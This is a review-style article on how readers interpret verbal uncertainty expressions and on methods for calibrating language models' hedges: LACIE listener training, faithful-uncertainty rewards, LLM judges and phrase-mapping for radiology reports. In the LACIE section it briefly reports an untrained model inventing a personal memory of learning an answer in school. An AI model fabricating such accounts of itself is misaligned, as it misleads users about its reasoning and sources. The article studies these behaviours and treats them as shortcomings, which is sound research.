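People make the same adjustment for human speakers. Schuster and Degen (2020), in *I know what you're probably going to say*, showed participants a machine containing blue and orange gumballs. A child who couldn't see into the machine asked for one colour, and an adult in a video replied that the child "might" get it, would "probably" get it or would get it. Participants could see the proportions, so they knew the child's true probability of getting that colour.

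One group watched a cautious speaker, who said "might" when 60% of the gumballs were the right colour and "probably" when 90% were. Another group watched a confident speaker, who said "probably" at 60% and "might" at 25%. After 20 videos, the first group expected their speaker to say "might" at 60%, and the second expected "probably". The cautious speaker had also said "might" more often overall, so participants could have learned only which word each speaker preferred. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the experiment with equal numbers of both words and still found a difference.

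A further experiment tested how 80 people interpreted the speaker's words. Participants heard the speaker's reply without seeing the machine, then distributed ten coins among nine possible machines to show which one they thought the speaker had seen. They inferred higher proportions from both "might" and "probably" when the cautious speaker used them.

Schuster and Degen explain this with a model in which each phrase u has a threshold θ, the lowest probability at which the speaker will use it, and a cost c, which is higher for phrases the speaker tends to avoid. If all probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the chance that the speaker chooses a phrase is proportional to

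$$\left(\frac{e^{-c_u}}{1-\theta_u}\right)^{\lambda}$$

as long as the true probability is above the threshold, and zero otherwise. Phrases with high thresholds are more informative, so speakers prefer them when they apply. The parameter λ sets how strong this preference is.

Suppose λ is 1, the costs are equal, "might" has a threshold of 10%, and a listener thinks the speaker's threshold for "probably" is equally likely to be 50% or 75%. At a true probability of 60%, a speaker with the 50% threshold could use either word and would say "might" 36% of the time. A speaker with the 75% threshold would have to say "might". Hearing "might" once at 60% therefore raises the listener's belief in the 75% threshold from 50% to 74%, and hearing it three times raises that belief to 96%. The listener will then take this speaker's "probably" to mean more than 75%.

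The researchers compared versions of the model in which listeners learn only thresholds, only costs, or both. The version in which they learn both was the most likely to produce the participants' answers in all three comparisons. By a simpler measure of fit, however, learning only thresholds did as well or better in two of them.

Annotators often see answers from several models, which makes adaptation harder. In *Speaker-specific adaptation to variable use of uncertainty expressions*, a 2019 study by the same two researchers, participants who heard both a cautious and a confident speaker formed different expectations of them on average. But when Schuster, Mayn and Demberg (2023), in *Working memory updating modulates adaptation to speaker-specific use of uncertainty expressions*, looked at individual participants, most had similar expectations of both speakers, and a smaller group had learned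 to tell them apart. In two new experiments, people who scored better on a memory-updating test distinguished more between the speakers. Those participants could see who was talking, but an annotator comparing two unlabelled answers may not know which model wrote which, and would probably learn a mixture of the two models' habits at best.

### Reliance without feedback

Most experiments on hedges and reliance test first impressions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* summarises a study by Kim and colleagues (2024) that compared confident answers with answers that began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure". People were less confident in the hedged answers and accepted them less often.

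Lower acceptance is useful only when the answers are wrong. In the 2026 puzzle study, people in the United Kingdom read recorded conversations in which a person told an AI which pieces to place, and judged whether the AI had chosen correctly. When they saw only its ordinary messages, they accepted 78% of its wrong placements and 79% of its correct ones. Precise descriptions of the chosen pieces reduced acceptance of wrong placements to 57%. Hedging produced the further fall from 59% to 34% mentioned earlier, when the researchers hedged only placements they knew to be wrong. When the hedges were instead based on the AI's own uncertainty, some were attached to correct placements. People accepted these 49% of the time, compared with 87% for the same placements without the hedge. This comparison involves only 13 placements, but it illustrates the risk that hedges will lead people to reject correct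 answers.

Reliance also depends on the language. Rathi and colleagues gave a similar trivia task to bilingual people, 45 for each pairing of English with French, German or Japanese. Each person answered 30 questions in each language. They relied on strengtheners 79% of the time in Japanese, 66% in English, 62% in German and 55% in French. The Japanese speakers relied more on every type of marked answer, including hedged ones, in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues suggest that people discount Japanese hedges because they are so common.

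The phrases may also explain part of the difference. The researchers took them from GPT-4o's answers in each language and grouped them by annotators' ratings of their strength. The most common Japanese hedges were mainly versions of "I think it's X", while the most common English ones were phrases like "It could be X" and "There is a possibility that it is X". In Marvin's game, where both phrases were in English, 44% of people relied on "I think it's" and only 8% on "It could be". Using bilingual participants rules out differences between groups of people, but not between the phrases in each category.

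### What a yes-or-no choice hides

Users either rely on an answer or look it up, so people who read a hedge differently can still act the same way. With one point to gain and one to lose, relying makes sense above 50%, so Ruth, who reads "probably" as 85%, and Daniel, who reads it as 55%, both rely on the answer. A third person who reads it as 45% looks the answer up, even though 45% is much closer to Daniel's reading than Ruth's 85% is. The near-perfect scores in the calibrated game therefore show that people came to act alike, but not that they read the hedges alike. One participant may have thought hedged answers were right 5% of the time and another 40%.

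People who read a hedge the same way can still make different choices. The first version of Marvin's game had no points, so participants decided for themselves how sure they needed to be. Only 56% relied on "It's very likely it's". If everyone had relied on any answer they thought more likely right than wrong, the other 44% must have read "very likely" as 50% or less, which is hard to believe when the Dutch counterpart of plain "likely" averaged 75%. More probably, many of them wanted more certainty before giving up the chance to look the answer up. Japanese readers gave strong phrases lower numbers than readers of six other languages did, yet reliance on strengtheners was highest in Japanese. The two studies used different people and phrases, but a lower reading evidently doesn't always mean less reliance.

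Changing the penalty would narrow the range of probabilities each person might mean by "probably". If a wrong answer loses L points instead of one, relying on the answer raises the expected score only when p is above L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of three points and 90% for a penalty of nine. Ruth would rely on "probably" at penalties of one and three but not nine, so she reads it as between 75% and 90%. Daniel would rely on it only at a penalty of one, so he reads it as between 50% and 75%. Someone who especially dislikes losing points would still look like someone who reads hedges as low probabilities. The puzzle study avoided this problem because it used separate questions for how confident the AI sounded, how likely it was to be right and what the participant would do next.

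## Training a model against a simulated reader

People who see enough outcomes learn what one model's hedges mean. A developer can also train the model to choose words that readers will understand correctly. This takes reactions to many thousands of wordings, far more than people can supply cheaply, so researchers use a second language model as the reader. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models this way on trivia questions.

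### How the training pairs arise

One model, the speaker, answers a question in a sentence or two that should show how confident it is. A second model, the listener, accepts or rejects the answer based only on how it sounds. The listener's instructions tell it to pretend that it knows nothing about the world and, for example, to accept an answer that begins "I'm 100% sure" and reject one that begins "I have no idea".

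The listener was bad at ignoring its own knowledge, and it accepted most answers when the same model played both roles. The researchers therefore delete the answer from the text so that the listener sees only the words around it, but this removes only exact matches. If the question is who wrote *Paradise Lost* and the speaker adds that the author was blind and also wrote *Paradise Regained*, the listener can still infer that the speaker named the right poet.

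For the training data, Mistral 7B answered each of 10,000 questions ten times. A copy of the model then acted as the listener and gave each answer a probability of acceptance. The researchers counted an answer as accepted if this probability was above 0.66. They chose that threshold because it was the median, so about half of the answers passed. The 0.66 is not the listener's estimate of the chance that an accepted answer was right.

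A correct answer that the listener accepts and a wrong answer that it rejects tie for the best outcome. A correct answer that it rejects ranks next, and a wrong answer that it accepts ranks last. This ranking allows five kinds of preference pair.

| Preferred answer | Other answer | Tone that wins |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | Correct, turned down | Confident |
| Wrong, turned down | Wrong, accepted | Unsure |
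| Correct, turned down | Wrong, accepted | Unsure |
| Correct, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Neither |
| Wrong, turned down | Correct, turned down | Neither |

The researchers kept 2,757 pairs of each kind, 13,785 in all, and trained several models on them with direct preference optimisation. An unsure tone wins in 5,514 pairs and a confident tone in 2,757, so the data favour caution two to one. Ordinary preference data have roughly the reverse bias. The researchers wanted some bias towards caution because they think it is worse for people to believe a wrong answer than to doubt a correct one.

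The pairs in the last row oddly teach the model to prefer a wrong answer to a correct one when both sound unsure, whereas Fein and colleagues' ideal order for reward models ranks the correct one higher. The pairs can be defended because a correct answer in an unsure tone misleads the reader, while a wrong answer in that tone doesn't. But the model could also learn to change its answer instead of its tone. The damage seems small, because Mistral 7B's accuracy on the questions it still answered was 59% before training and 60% afterwards.

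### What the training changed

The Mistral listener also scored the trained models' answers to 1,000 new questions. AUROC here is the chance that the listener rates a random correct answer as more acceptable than a random wrong one.

| Speaker | AUROC | Calibration error | Accepted answers that were correct | Questions left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.54 → 0.74 | 15 → 12 points | 56% → 69% | 1% → 25% |
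| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 → 0.72 | 19 → 12 points | 55% → 70% | 13% → 35% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 → 0.80 | 27 → 14 points | 58% → 84% | 13% → 33% |

Before training, the models sounded almost equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Training that rewarded correct answers and ignored the listener raised AUROC to only 0.58–0.65, so most of the gain came from the listener's verdicts. Chat-trained versions of the models also improved, but by less.

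The abstentions in the last column were surprising, because every response in the training data answered the question. The models evidently generalized from sounding unsure to saying "I don't know". The questions they skipped tended to be harder for them. Before this training, Mistral 7B got 33% of those questions right, compared with 62% of the rest. Even so, skipping them lost about eight correct answers per hundred questions.

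A speaker trained and tested on one simulated listener may have learned only that listener's quirks, so the test with people matters more. In that test, people saw Mistral 7B's answers to 100 questions from before and after training, presented as a teammate's answers in a trivia game. The test excluded responses to questions people already knew the answer to.

| Verdict | Before training | After training |
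|---|---|---|
| Correct answer accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Correct answer turned down | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answer accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong answer turned down | 10 | 24 |

People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and almost as many correct ones, even though the simulated listener was trained without human verdicts. Part of the drop may have nothing to do with hedges. The trained model often declined to answer, and if the 100 questions included some of those replies, people would have rejected them.

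Only five people took part, and the paper gives no figure for how far they agreed. The verdicts add up to 79 and 78, the same as the number of answers left after the exclusions, so apparently each answer got only one verdict and agreement couldn't be measured. The researchers also kept only people who judged four practice answers, each obviously confident or obviously unsure, as expected. The result shows that the training works for five careful people taken together, but not whether it worked equally well for each of them.

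The scoring rule may also have caused some disagreement. People gained a point for accepting a correct answer or turning down a wrong one, lost a point for accepting a wrong one, and lost half a point for turning down a correct one. If an answer has a probability p of being right, accepting it scores 2p − 1 on average and turning it down scores 1 − 1.5p, so accepting scores higher only when p is above 57%. But the instructions told people to turn down answers they thought less than 50% likely to be right. Two people who read "probably" as 55%, as Daniel does, could therefore give opposite verdicts if one followed the 50% threshold and the other followed the scoring rule.

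Training against a listener also rewards anything that makes a correct answer convincing. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, the trained model answered December with 100% confidence and gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." The untrained model had supported the same answer with an invented memory of learning about it in school. The preference order doesn't penalise such inventions as long as the answer is correct.

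### One listener for everybody

Suppose Ruth and Daniel replaced the listener. Daniel reads every hedge as a lower probability than Ruth does, but they rank the hedges in the same order. If each accepts the half of the answers that sounds more confident to them, they accept the same answers and produce identical training pairs. Setting the threshold at the median therefore removes the effect of one reader assigning lower probabilities than another. Real readers' thresholds don't move with the median. If both rely on an answer only when they think it at least 60% likely to be right, Ruth relies on "probably" and Daniel doesn't.

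The threshold also discards most of what a hedge can express. An answer with an acceptance probability of 0.67 counts the same as one with 0.99, so the speaker doesn't learn from the pairs to say "probably" at 70% and "almost certainly" at 95%. In *Linguistic Calibration of Longform Generations*, Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B for linguistic calibration with a finer reward, which gives the model a reason to distinguish 70% from 95%. But their model can also state a percentage, which largely avoids the problem of differing readings.

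The LACIE researchers also trained Mistral 7B against a second listener, Llama 3 8B, whose acceptance threshold was much higher. With this listener, AUROC reached 0.65 instead of 0.74, while calibration error fell to 6 points instead of 12. They conclude that the method is robust to the choice of listener, and the direction of the gains supports this. But the size of the gains depended a good deal on the listener, and the method provides no way to tell which of the two is closer to human readers.

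### How language models read hedges

Belem and colleagues also asked ten language models their questions about Maria's boss and other strangers, and scored the models on the same two measures as people. Higher proportional agreement and lower mean absolute error are better. In the table, the second and third columns cover statements nobody could check, and the last covers common knowledge, such as who painted the *Mona Lisa*.

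| Reader | Proportional agreement | Mean absolute error | Agreement, common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average individual | 17.6 | 8.9 points | 16.7 |
| Gemini | 25.4 | 4.1 points | 21.3 |
| GPT-4 | 24.4 | 4.6 points | 22.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 23.6 | 5.6 points | 18.9 |
| GPT-4o | 18.9 | 5.6 points | 15.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.8 | 12.0 points | 10.1 |
| OLMo 7B | 11.1 | 21.4 points | 7.6 |

Seven of the ten models scored significantly higher than the average individual on proportional agreement with the human answers. This is not strong evidence for using a model as the listener, because the measure favours a reader who always picks the most popular number. A model that reproduced the human answers perfectly, including their spread, would score only 17.6. A model can beat individuals on this measure only by varying less than they do, and Belem and colleagues found that the models' answers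 clustered on fewer numbers. Making the models' output more random made most models' answers more varied, but not GPT-4's.

A model with a good score therefore approximates the typical reader reasonably well but represents a population of readers poorly. Llama 3 8B doesn't match even the typical reader particularly well. Its average readings differed from the human averages by 12 points, more than most people's did.

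The last column shows a different problem, which is that the models' own beliefs affected how they interpreted the speaker. When the statements were common knowledge, agreement fell by 0.9 points for people and by an average of 4.3 points for the models. Six of the best models rated the same hedge an average of 7 points lower when the statement was false than when it was true. For "possible", the gap reached 49.5 points. With 400 further statements from school science tests, the gap ranged from about 6 to 17 points in the nine models that showed one reliably.

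This also affects what models write. Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines about two invented studies, each reporting that scientists thought a conclusion "probable". ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that human activity drives climate change, but for the conclusion that vaccination increases the chance of autism, it wrote of a "possible link".

If a simulated listener already knows the answers, it can make an empty hedge look informative in the training signal. Suppose a speaker says "it's possible that" before every answer and is right half the time. A listener that knows the answers might read the phrase as 75% when the answer is right and 25% when it is wrong, for an average squared error of 0.0625, so the speaker seems to be communicating well. A person who doesn't know the answers reads the phrase as 50% every time, for an error of 0.25, and learns nothing from it.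 LACIE deletes the answer from the text the listener reads, which is a good defence to the extent that the remaining text doesn't give the answer away.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at setting their beliefs aside. The comparison is also limited because all the human participants were in the United States. Belem and colleagues mention work by Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), who compared models' readings in English and Chinese and found that GPT-4's readings differed from Americans' when it was prompted in Chinese. This isn't necessarily an error, because Chinese readers might also differ from Americans. A simulated reader that matches American readers could still train a model to hedge badly in Japanese, where people gave strong phrases lower readings than in six other languages.

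### Training words to match internal confidence

More recent work mostly aims for faithful calibration, which is agreement between a model's expressed and internal confidence, whether or not its answers are right. Researchers estimate internal confidence by asking the model the same question repeatedly. Suppose a model writes "Columbus was probably born in Genoa", and of 20 further answers, 16 agree with Genoa, two leave the matter open and two contradict it. If an open answer counts as half a contradiction, internal confidence is 1 − 3/20, or 85%.

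Another language model, the judge, then rates how decisive the sentence sounds, from 0 to 1. The faithfulness of the sentence is

$$F = 1 - |\text{decisiveness} - \text{internal confidence}|$$

A judge following one widely used set of instructions rates a sentence with "probably" at 0.689, which gives a faithfulness score of 0.84. A faithfulness score always depends on whose reading is used, so the same sentence would score 1.00 with Ruth's reading and 0.70 with Daniel's.

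Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a 2025 method by Eikema and colleagues, trains a model directly on example answers whose hedges come from simple sentence templates. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), Liu, Caciularu and colleagues instead train a model to attach a confidence score to each sentence and turn the scores into words afterwards. Their training uses no judge of wording. The main reward is 1 − (c − g)², averaged over the sentences, where c is the stated score and g is the internal confidence. Smaller additional rewards keep the answers accurate and in the right format.

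Their new element is to ask the model how well it has done. For each answer, the model predicts how closely its stated confidence matches its internal confidence, and the researchers compare this with the share of sentences in which the two are actually within 0.1 of each other. If the prediction is F_pred and the real share is F_gold, then

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

When an answer is more faithful than the average answer sampled for the same question, training multiplies its lead by 1 + Z. Suppose an answer leads by one point and all of its sentences are within 0.1. If the model predicted 0.8, Z is 0.96 and the lead grows to 1.96. If it predicted 0.2, Z is 0.36 and the lead grows only to 1.36. Training therefore favours faithful answers that the model correctly predicted would be faithful.

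In a separate step, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap Google model, picks a hedge from a list to match each sentence's number and rewrites the sentence to include it. A developer can change the style of the hedges without repeating the training. The table shows average faithfulness over ten sets of questions, after training on 2,000 questions from only one of those sets.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
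|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (words) | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (numbers) | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| With metacognitive feedback (numbers) | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| With metacognitive feedback, rewritten (words) | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Much larger models scored lower, even with a prompt that encouraged faithful hedging. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 and GPT-5 scored 0.61. The paper reports a gain of up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning, but that figure is for Qwen3, and the gain for Llama was 9%. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning also lowered Qwen3's accuracy from 55% to 38%. With the new method, it was 57%.

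The scores need a better baseline than the paper's 0.5, which is meant to be the score of a model whose stated confidence ignores its internal confidence. The average gives equal weight to each part of the range of internal confidence. If that range is the whole scale, a model that always sounds certain does get 0.5, but one that calls everything fifty-fifty is off by at most 50 points and by 25 on average, so it gets 0.75, more than GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The trained models still beat that score, though their lead is nearer to 0.08 than to the 0.33 they have over the paper's baseline. Liu and colleagues also find that the trained models do about equally well at every level of internal confidence, which a model that always gave the same answer would not.

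Another weakness of the result for words is that Flash-Lite both inserts the hedges and rates how decisive they sound. If it interprets "most likely" unusually, it may use and score the phrase in the same unusual way, so the error cancels out. A person would notice the mismatch. Liu and colleagues asked people to compare the rewritten answers with those from Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, and the rewritten answers won at least 95% of the time for diversity, naturalness, helpfulness and fit to the context, but none of these criteria measures the probability that a hedge conveys.

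### What the judge's instructions settle in advance

Successive papers have reused the judge's instructions with small changes. The version in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* includes rated examples and several rankings, one of which lists "likely" as more assertive than "probable".

That ranking has some support as a statement about averages. In Marvin's trivia game, far more people relied on "It is likely it's" than on "It is probable it's". But suppose people read "likely" as 3 points higher than "probable" on average, and the difference varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points. Then 38% of them would rank the two words the other way. A model that learned from this judge would switch from "probable" to "likely" as it became more confident, and those readers would think its confidence had dropped.

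Some of the other instructions are harder to defend. The scale is supposed to measure how assertive the speaker is, but the instructions rank "chances are slight" above "highly unlikely", as if it measured how probable the event is. Someone who calls an event highly unlikely is taking a fairly firm position. One of the examples is rated only 0.129 even though it makes a confident claim. It states that there's little chance that anyone other than a certain Peruvian novelist directed a film, which implies that the novelist did. The rating is apparently low because "little chance" on its own means a low probability.

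The instructions also give the highest score, 1.0, to an answer that avoids the question, such as "not enough information". Tao and colleagues told their human raters to give refusals a 0. A reply such as "I cannot confirm the date" would therefore be at opposite ends of the two scales, although both are supposed to measure how confident a text sounds to people.

### How well the judges match people

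Before using a judge, the same researchers compared two candidate judges with human ratings. For short answers, they inserted hedges from a public survey of probability words and used the survey's ratings as the target. For longer texts, they used the assertiveness ratings that Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues had collected. The typical error in the table is the root mean squared error on a 100-point scale.

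| Judge | Short answers: correlation | Typical error | Longer texts: correlation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one text at a time | 0.87 | 14 points | 0.62 | 21 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 20 at a time | 0.88 | 14 points | 0.63 | 19 points |
| Flash-Lite, one text at a time | 0.44 | 33 points | 0.60 | 21 points |
| Flash-Lite, 20 at a time | 0.83 | 17 points | 0.49 | 20 points |

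Gemini 2.5 Flash does well on short answers, but the test is a little too easy because some of the rated examples in the model's instructions appear to come from the same survey, which gave it part of the scale. Flash-Lite, the model that scored the hedges for Liu and colleagues, is much less reliable. Its correlation with people's ratings on short answers nearly doubled when it was given 20 texts together, perhaps because it could compare them. Liu and colleagues report that they repeated an earlier paper's checks and confirmed that Flash-Lite's judgements agree with people's.

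The correlations for longer texts are low, but not much lower than a human coder's would be. The 14 coders who rated those texts agreed only moderately. One coder's ratings would correlate with the average of the others at roughly 0.65 if all 14 had rated every text, and at roughly 0.5 if only five had. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a correlation of 0.63, is about as good as one more coder.

That is a respectable result for a judge, but we wouldn't let a single human coder decide how all readers understand a model's hedges, and relying on one judge has the same problem. Comparing the judge's answers with average human ratings doesn't reveal it. If half of all readers took a phrase to mean 80% and half took it to mean 40%, a judge that answered 60% would get a perfect score.

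### Training against many readers

A developer could replace the single listener with a sample of readers who interpret hedges as differently as real people do. For each candidate answer, the program would draw several readers, look up or predict the probability each would infer from the wording, and penalize the answer by the average squared error of those probabilities against the truth. The expected penalty then includes the variance of the readings, as in the earlier comparison of hedges with plain statements. With one listener, this variance is always zero, so training never discourages a hedge for being ambiguous.

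The following figures are invented, but the split over "possible" resembles what surveys find. The claim has a 30% chance of being true.

| Wording | Readings | Cost with one average reader | Cost with a sample of readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's possible" | Half 50%, half 10% | 0.210 | 0.250 |
| "It's unlikely" | Average 20%, standard deviation 8 points | 0.220 | 0.226 |
| "There's about a 30% chance" | Average 30%, standard deviation 3 points | 0.210 | 0.211 |

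A single listener with the average reading prefers "possible" to "unlikely". The sample of readers prefers "unlikely", because it is only slightly off for nearly all of them, while "possible" is 20 points off for every reader.

Adding readers to LACIE without changing its verdicts would work less well. Suppose a share a of the readers accepts a wording. Under the scoring rule from the human test, the expected score is

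$$a(2p - 1) + (1 - a)(1 - 1.5p)$$

This is linear in a, so the best wording is always one that every reader accepts or one that every reader rejects. At p = 70%, unanimous acceptance gives 0.40, while a hedge that 60% of readers accept gives 0.22. The model would learn to avoid words that divide readers, which is useful, but it would also stop expressing anything between confidence and doubt. For it to keep expressing intermediate levels of confidence, the readers have to supply probabilities instead of only accepting or rejecting.

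Finding the readers is the harder part. Copies of one language model would not differ enough, judging by how little the models in Belem and colleagues' study varied. Surveys contain readings from hundreds of people, but only for short lists of phrases, and a large part of LACIE's appeal is that its listener also reacts to tone and detail. One could train a model on individual ratings, like the 50,000 that Tao and colleagues collected, to predict the spread of readings for a sentence. It would need the unfiltered ratings, including careless ones, because the filter removed most of the disagreement.

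Each of these training methods uses only one simulated reader at a time, and there appears to be no published attempt to use several. Training against several readers would probably make the model give percentages much more often, because readers vary more in how they interpret almost any verbal hedge than in how they interpret a number.

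## Scoring calibration when a hedge stands for a range: radiologists and language models

A developer can also leave a model unchanged and correct its hedges afterwards. To find which ones need it, the developer has to score phrases that have no single meaning. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) do this in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* by treating each phrase as a probability distribution. They tested the method on hospital radiologists and language models.

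### Dividing an answer among several bins

Ordinary calibration error puts each answer in one bin, according to its stated confidence. Wang and colleagues divide each answer among all the bins, in proportion to the weight that its phrase's distribution has in each. Let w_nm be the weight that the phrase in answer n has in bin m, and let y_n be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The share correct in bin m is then

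$$\hat r_m = \frac{\sum_n w_{nm}\, y_n}{\sum_n w_{nm}}$$

The same weights give the bin's average confidence and its share of the answers. The rest of the calculation doesn't change.

Suppose a quarter of readers take "maybe" to mean 30%, half take it to mean 50% and a quarter 70%. Half take "likely" to mean 70% and the other half 90%. A model uses "maybe" 40 times and is right 20 times, and uses "likely" 60 times and is right 48 times.

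| Reading | Answers with "maybe" | Answers with "likely" | Correct | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 0 | 5 (50%) | 20 points | 2 points |
| 50% | 20 | 0 | 10 (50%) | 0 points | 0 points |
| 70% | 10 | 30 | 29 (72.5%) | 2.5 points | 1 point |
| 90% | 0 | 30 | 24 (80%) | 10 points | 3 points |

The calibration error is 6 points. It would be zero if each phrase stood for its average reading, 50% and 80%, so the new measure detects a problem that using averages would miss.

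The calibration error pooled across readers still understates the problem. People who read "maybe" as 70% overestimate the probability by 20 points, and people who read "likely" as 70% underestimate it by 10. These errors nearly cancel in the 70% bin, even though different people make them. If every reader considers "likely" stronger than "maybe", the average reader's own calibration error is 10 points.

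A model that uses only one broad phrase can't have zero calibration error. Wang and colleagues suggest Beta(2, 2), a wide curve centred on 50%, for "maybe". A model that always says "maybe" and is right half the time has an error of about 19 percentage points. That is fair if the curve represents differences between readers, since most of them overestimate or underestimate how often the model is right. It seems harsh if the curve represents the range one reader has in mind, because someone who takes "maybe" to mean anything from 20% to 80% hasn't been misled. Wang and colleagues want their distributions to represent both, and the formula treats them alike.

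### A map from one phrase to another

The next step is to tell the speaker which phrase to use instead. For each pair of phrases, Wang and colleagues calculate what would happen to the calibration error if the speaker replaced every k with l, and divide by a_k, the share of all uses that k accounts for:

$$C_{kl} = \frac{ECE(k \to l) - ECE}{a_k}$$

Suppose the model in the example were right in only 33 of its 60 answers with "likely". Its error would be 19 points. Changing every "likely" to "maybe" would lower the error by 7.5 points, to 11.5. Dividing that change by 0.6, the share of answers reworded, gives −12.5. Changing every "maybe" to "likely" would raise the error by 8 points, to 27, and dividing by 0.4 gives +20.

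The next step is to calculate how much of each phrase to move, using optimal transport, a method for finding the most efficient way to move quantities from sources to destinations. The calculation finds the shares T_kl that minimise the sum of C_kl × T_kl, with a penalty for changing how often each phrase appears overall. With a weak penalty, the map in this example turns every "likely" into "maybe". Wang and colleagues warn against such solutions. A radiologist who changed every "present" to "maybe" might be better calibrated, but the reports would be much less informative.

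A map can also recommend changing, say, 30% of the uses of "likely" to "maybe", without identifying which ones. The method picks them at random, but a person could do better by changing the weakest cases.

### Radiologists' reports

Wang and colleagues collected 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from a Boston hospital, each pair from scans taken within 12 hours of each other. CT scans show more detail, so the researchers used the CT report to judge the X-ray report. A language model extracted each finding and its phrase, such as "likely pneumonia". The researchers used half of the pairs to fit the maps and half to test them.

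The distributions came from a survey of 142 radiologists, who disagreed widely about some phrases. For "possibly", 17.6% chose a range of 10 to 25%, 16.9% chose 25 to 75%, and 4.9% chose 0 to 5%. The researchers gave each phrase the Beta distribution with the same average and variance as the survey answers, so its spread reflects the disagreement.

Radiologists were generally underconfident with weak phrases like "possibly" and overconfident with strong ones like "likely". They also tended to be underconfident about atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung) and overconfident about infection. For edema (fluid in the lungs), the map recommended replacing "present" and "likely" with "may". For atelectasis, the paper's main text recommends replacing "absent" with "may", but a figure caption has "may" replacing "present". Only the main text's version would correct underconfidence. Both maps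 reduced calibration error on the test reports.

These maps may not suit everyday practice. Doctors probably order a CT scan soon after an X-ray when they suspect that the X-ray missed something, so "absent" may be wrong more often in this sample than elsewhere. CT reports contain hedges too, and the method oddly counts a hedged finding as present by the share of the phrase's distribution that lies above 50%. If "likely" follows Beta(6, 2), which has an average of 75%, the finding counts as 94% present. The survey also asked radiologists what the phrases mean, but mostly other doctors act on the reports.

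Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether radiologists would accept the suggestions or could adjust their wording while dictating. The improvement they report assumes that radiologists follow the map exactly. If radiologists did, their colleagues might gradually learn that "may" had become stronger, as players of Marvin's trivia game learned what his phrases meant, and the map would then need refitting.

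### The same map for language models

For language models, the researchers asked GPT-4o for 12 phrases and a Beta distribution for each, and had models choose one phrase per answer. The table compares the map with histogram binning, which replaces each confidence level with the share of answers at that level that were correct. SciQ contains science exam questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions. The errors in the table are calculated from each phrase's average so that the methods are comparable.

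| Model | Test | Before | Phrase map | Binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | SciQ | 7 points | 8 points | 7 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SciQ | 6 points | 7 points | 6 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | SciQ | 17 points | 6 points | 7 points |
| GPT-4o | TruthfulQA | 22 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | TruthfulQA | 25 points | 4 points | 4 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | TruthfulQA | 28 points | 7 points | 7 points |

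The map helps only where calibration was poor. It is about as effective as binning, with the advantage that it produces a phrase instead of a number.

GPT-4o's calibration error on SciQ was 20 points when the phrases and their distributions came from a survey of 123 people, and 11 points when they came from GPT-4o itself. The other two models showed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues conclude that it works better to let a model rely on its own perception of the phrases. But readers don't have GPT-4o's definitions, so the survey figure is closer to what they would experience. The comparison is imperfect because the two lists contained different phrases.

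### Rewriting whole answers

Replacing one phrase with another is awkward when an answer contains several hedges or none. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) therefore have a language model rewrite the whole answer, using hedges from a list that gives a distribution for each.

The researchers built the list by asking advanced language models for expressions ranging from "I have no idea" to "without a doubt". For each expression, another model wrote 20 sentences based on statements that nobody could check, such as "The neighbour is home". Three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each rated every sentence three times from 0 to 100. The researchers then fitted a Beta distribution to the scores for each expression, up to 180 in all. The rating models' instructions included example hedges with the average and standard deviation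 of human ratings.

To correct an answer, the program first estimates how likely it is to be right. The most successful estimate came from asking the model the same question 20 times. If 18 answers agree, the estimate is Beta(18, 2), with an average μ of 90%. A correction called Platt scaling then adjusts the average:

$$\mu' = \sigma\!\left(w \ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + b\right)$$

The researchers fit w and b to questions with known answers. With w at 0.5 and b at 0, for example, 90% becomes 75%. The sum α + β, which sets how narrow the curve is, stays at 20, so the result is Beta(15, 5). The program finds the 30 hedges whose averages are closest to that curve's, keeps the five whose whole curves are most similar to it, and gives them to the model that rewrites the answer.

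This result is an average over five open models, using the estimate from repeated answers. AUROC here is based on how confident the wording sounds.

| Test | Reduction in calibration error | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 50% | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 59% | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| TruthfulQA | 45% | 0.61 | 0.66 |

Asking the models to hedge when unsure usually changed calibration very little. The rewritten answers are clearly better calibrated by this measure, but their wording still separates right from wrong answers only modestly.

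### Three models are not a population of readers

The three models that rated the hedges on the list also scored the rewritten answers, so any unusual reading of a hedge that they share doesn't show up in the scores. The same could happen when Flash-Lite both inserted and rated hedges. No people judged the rewritten answers.

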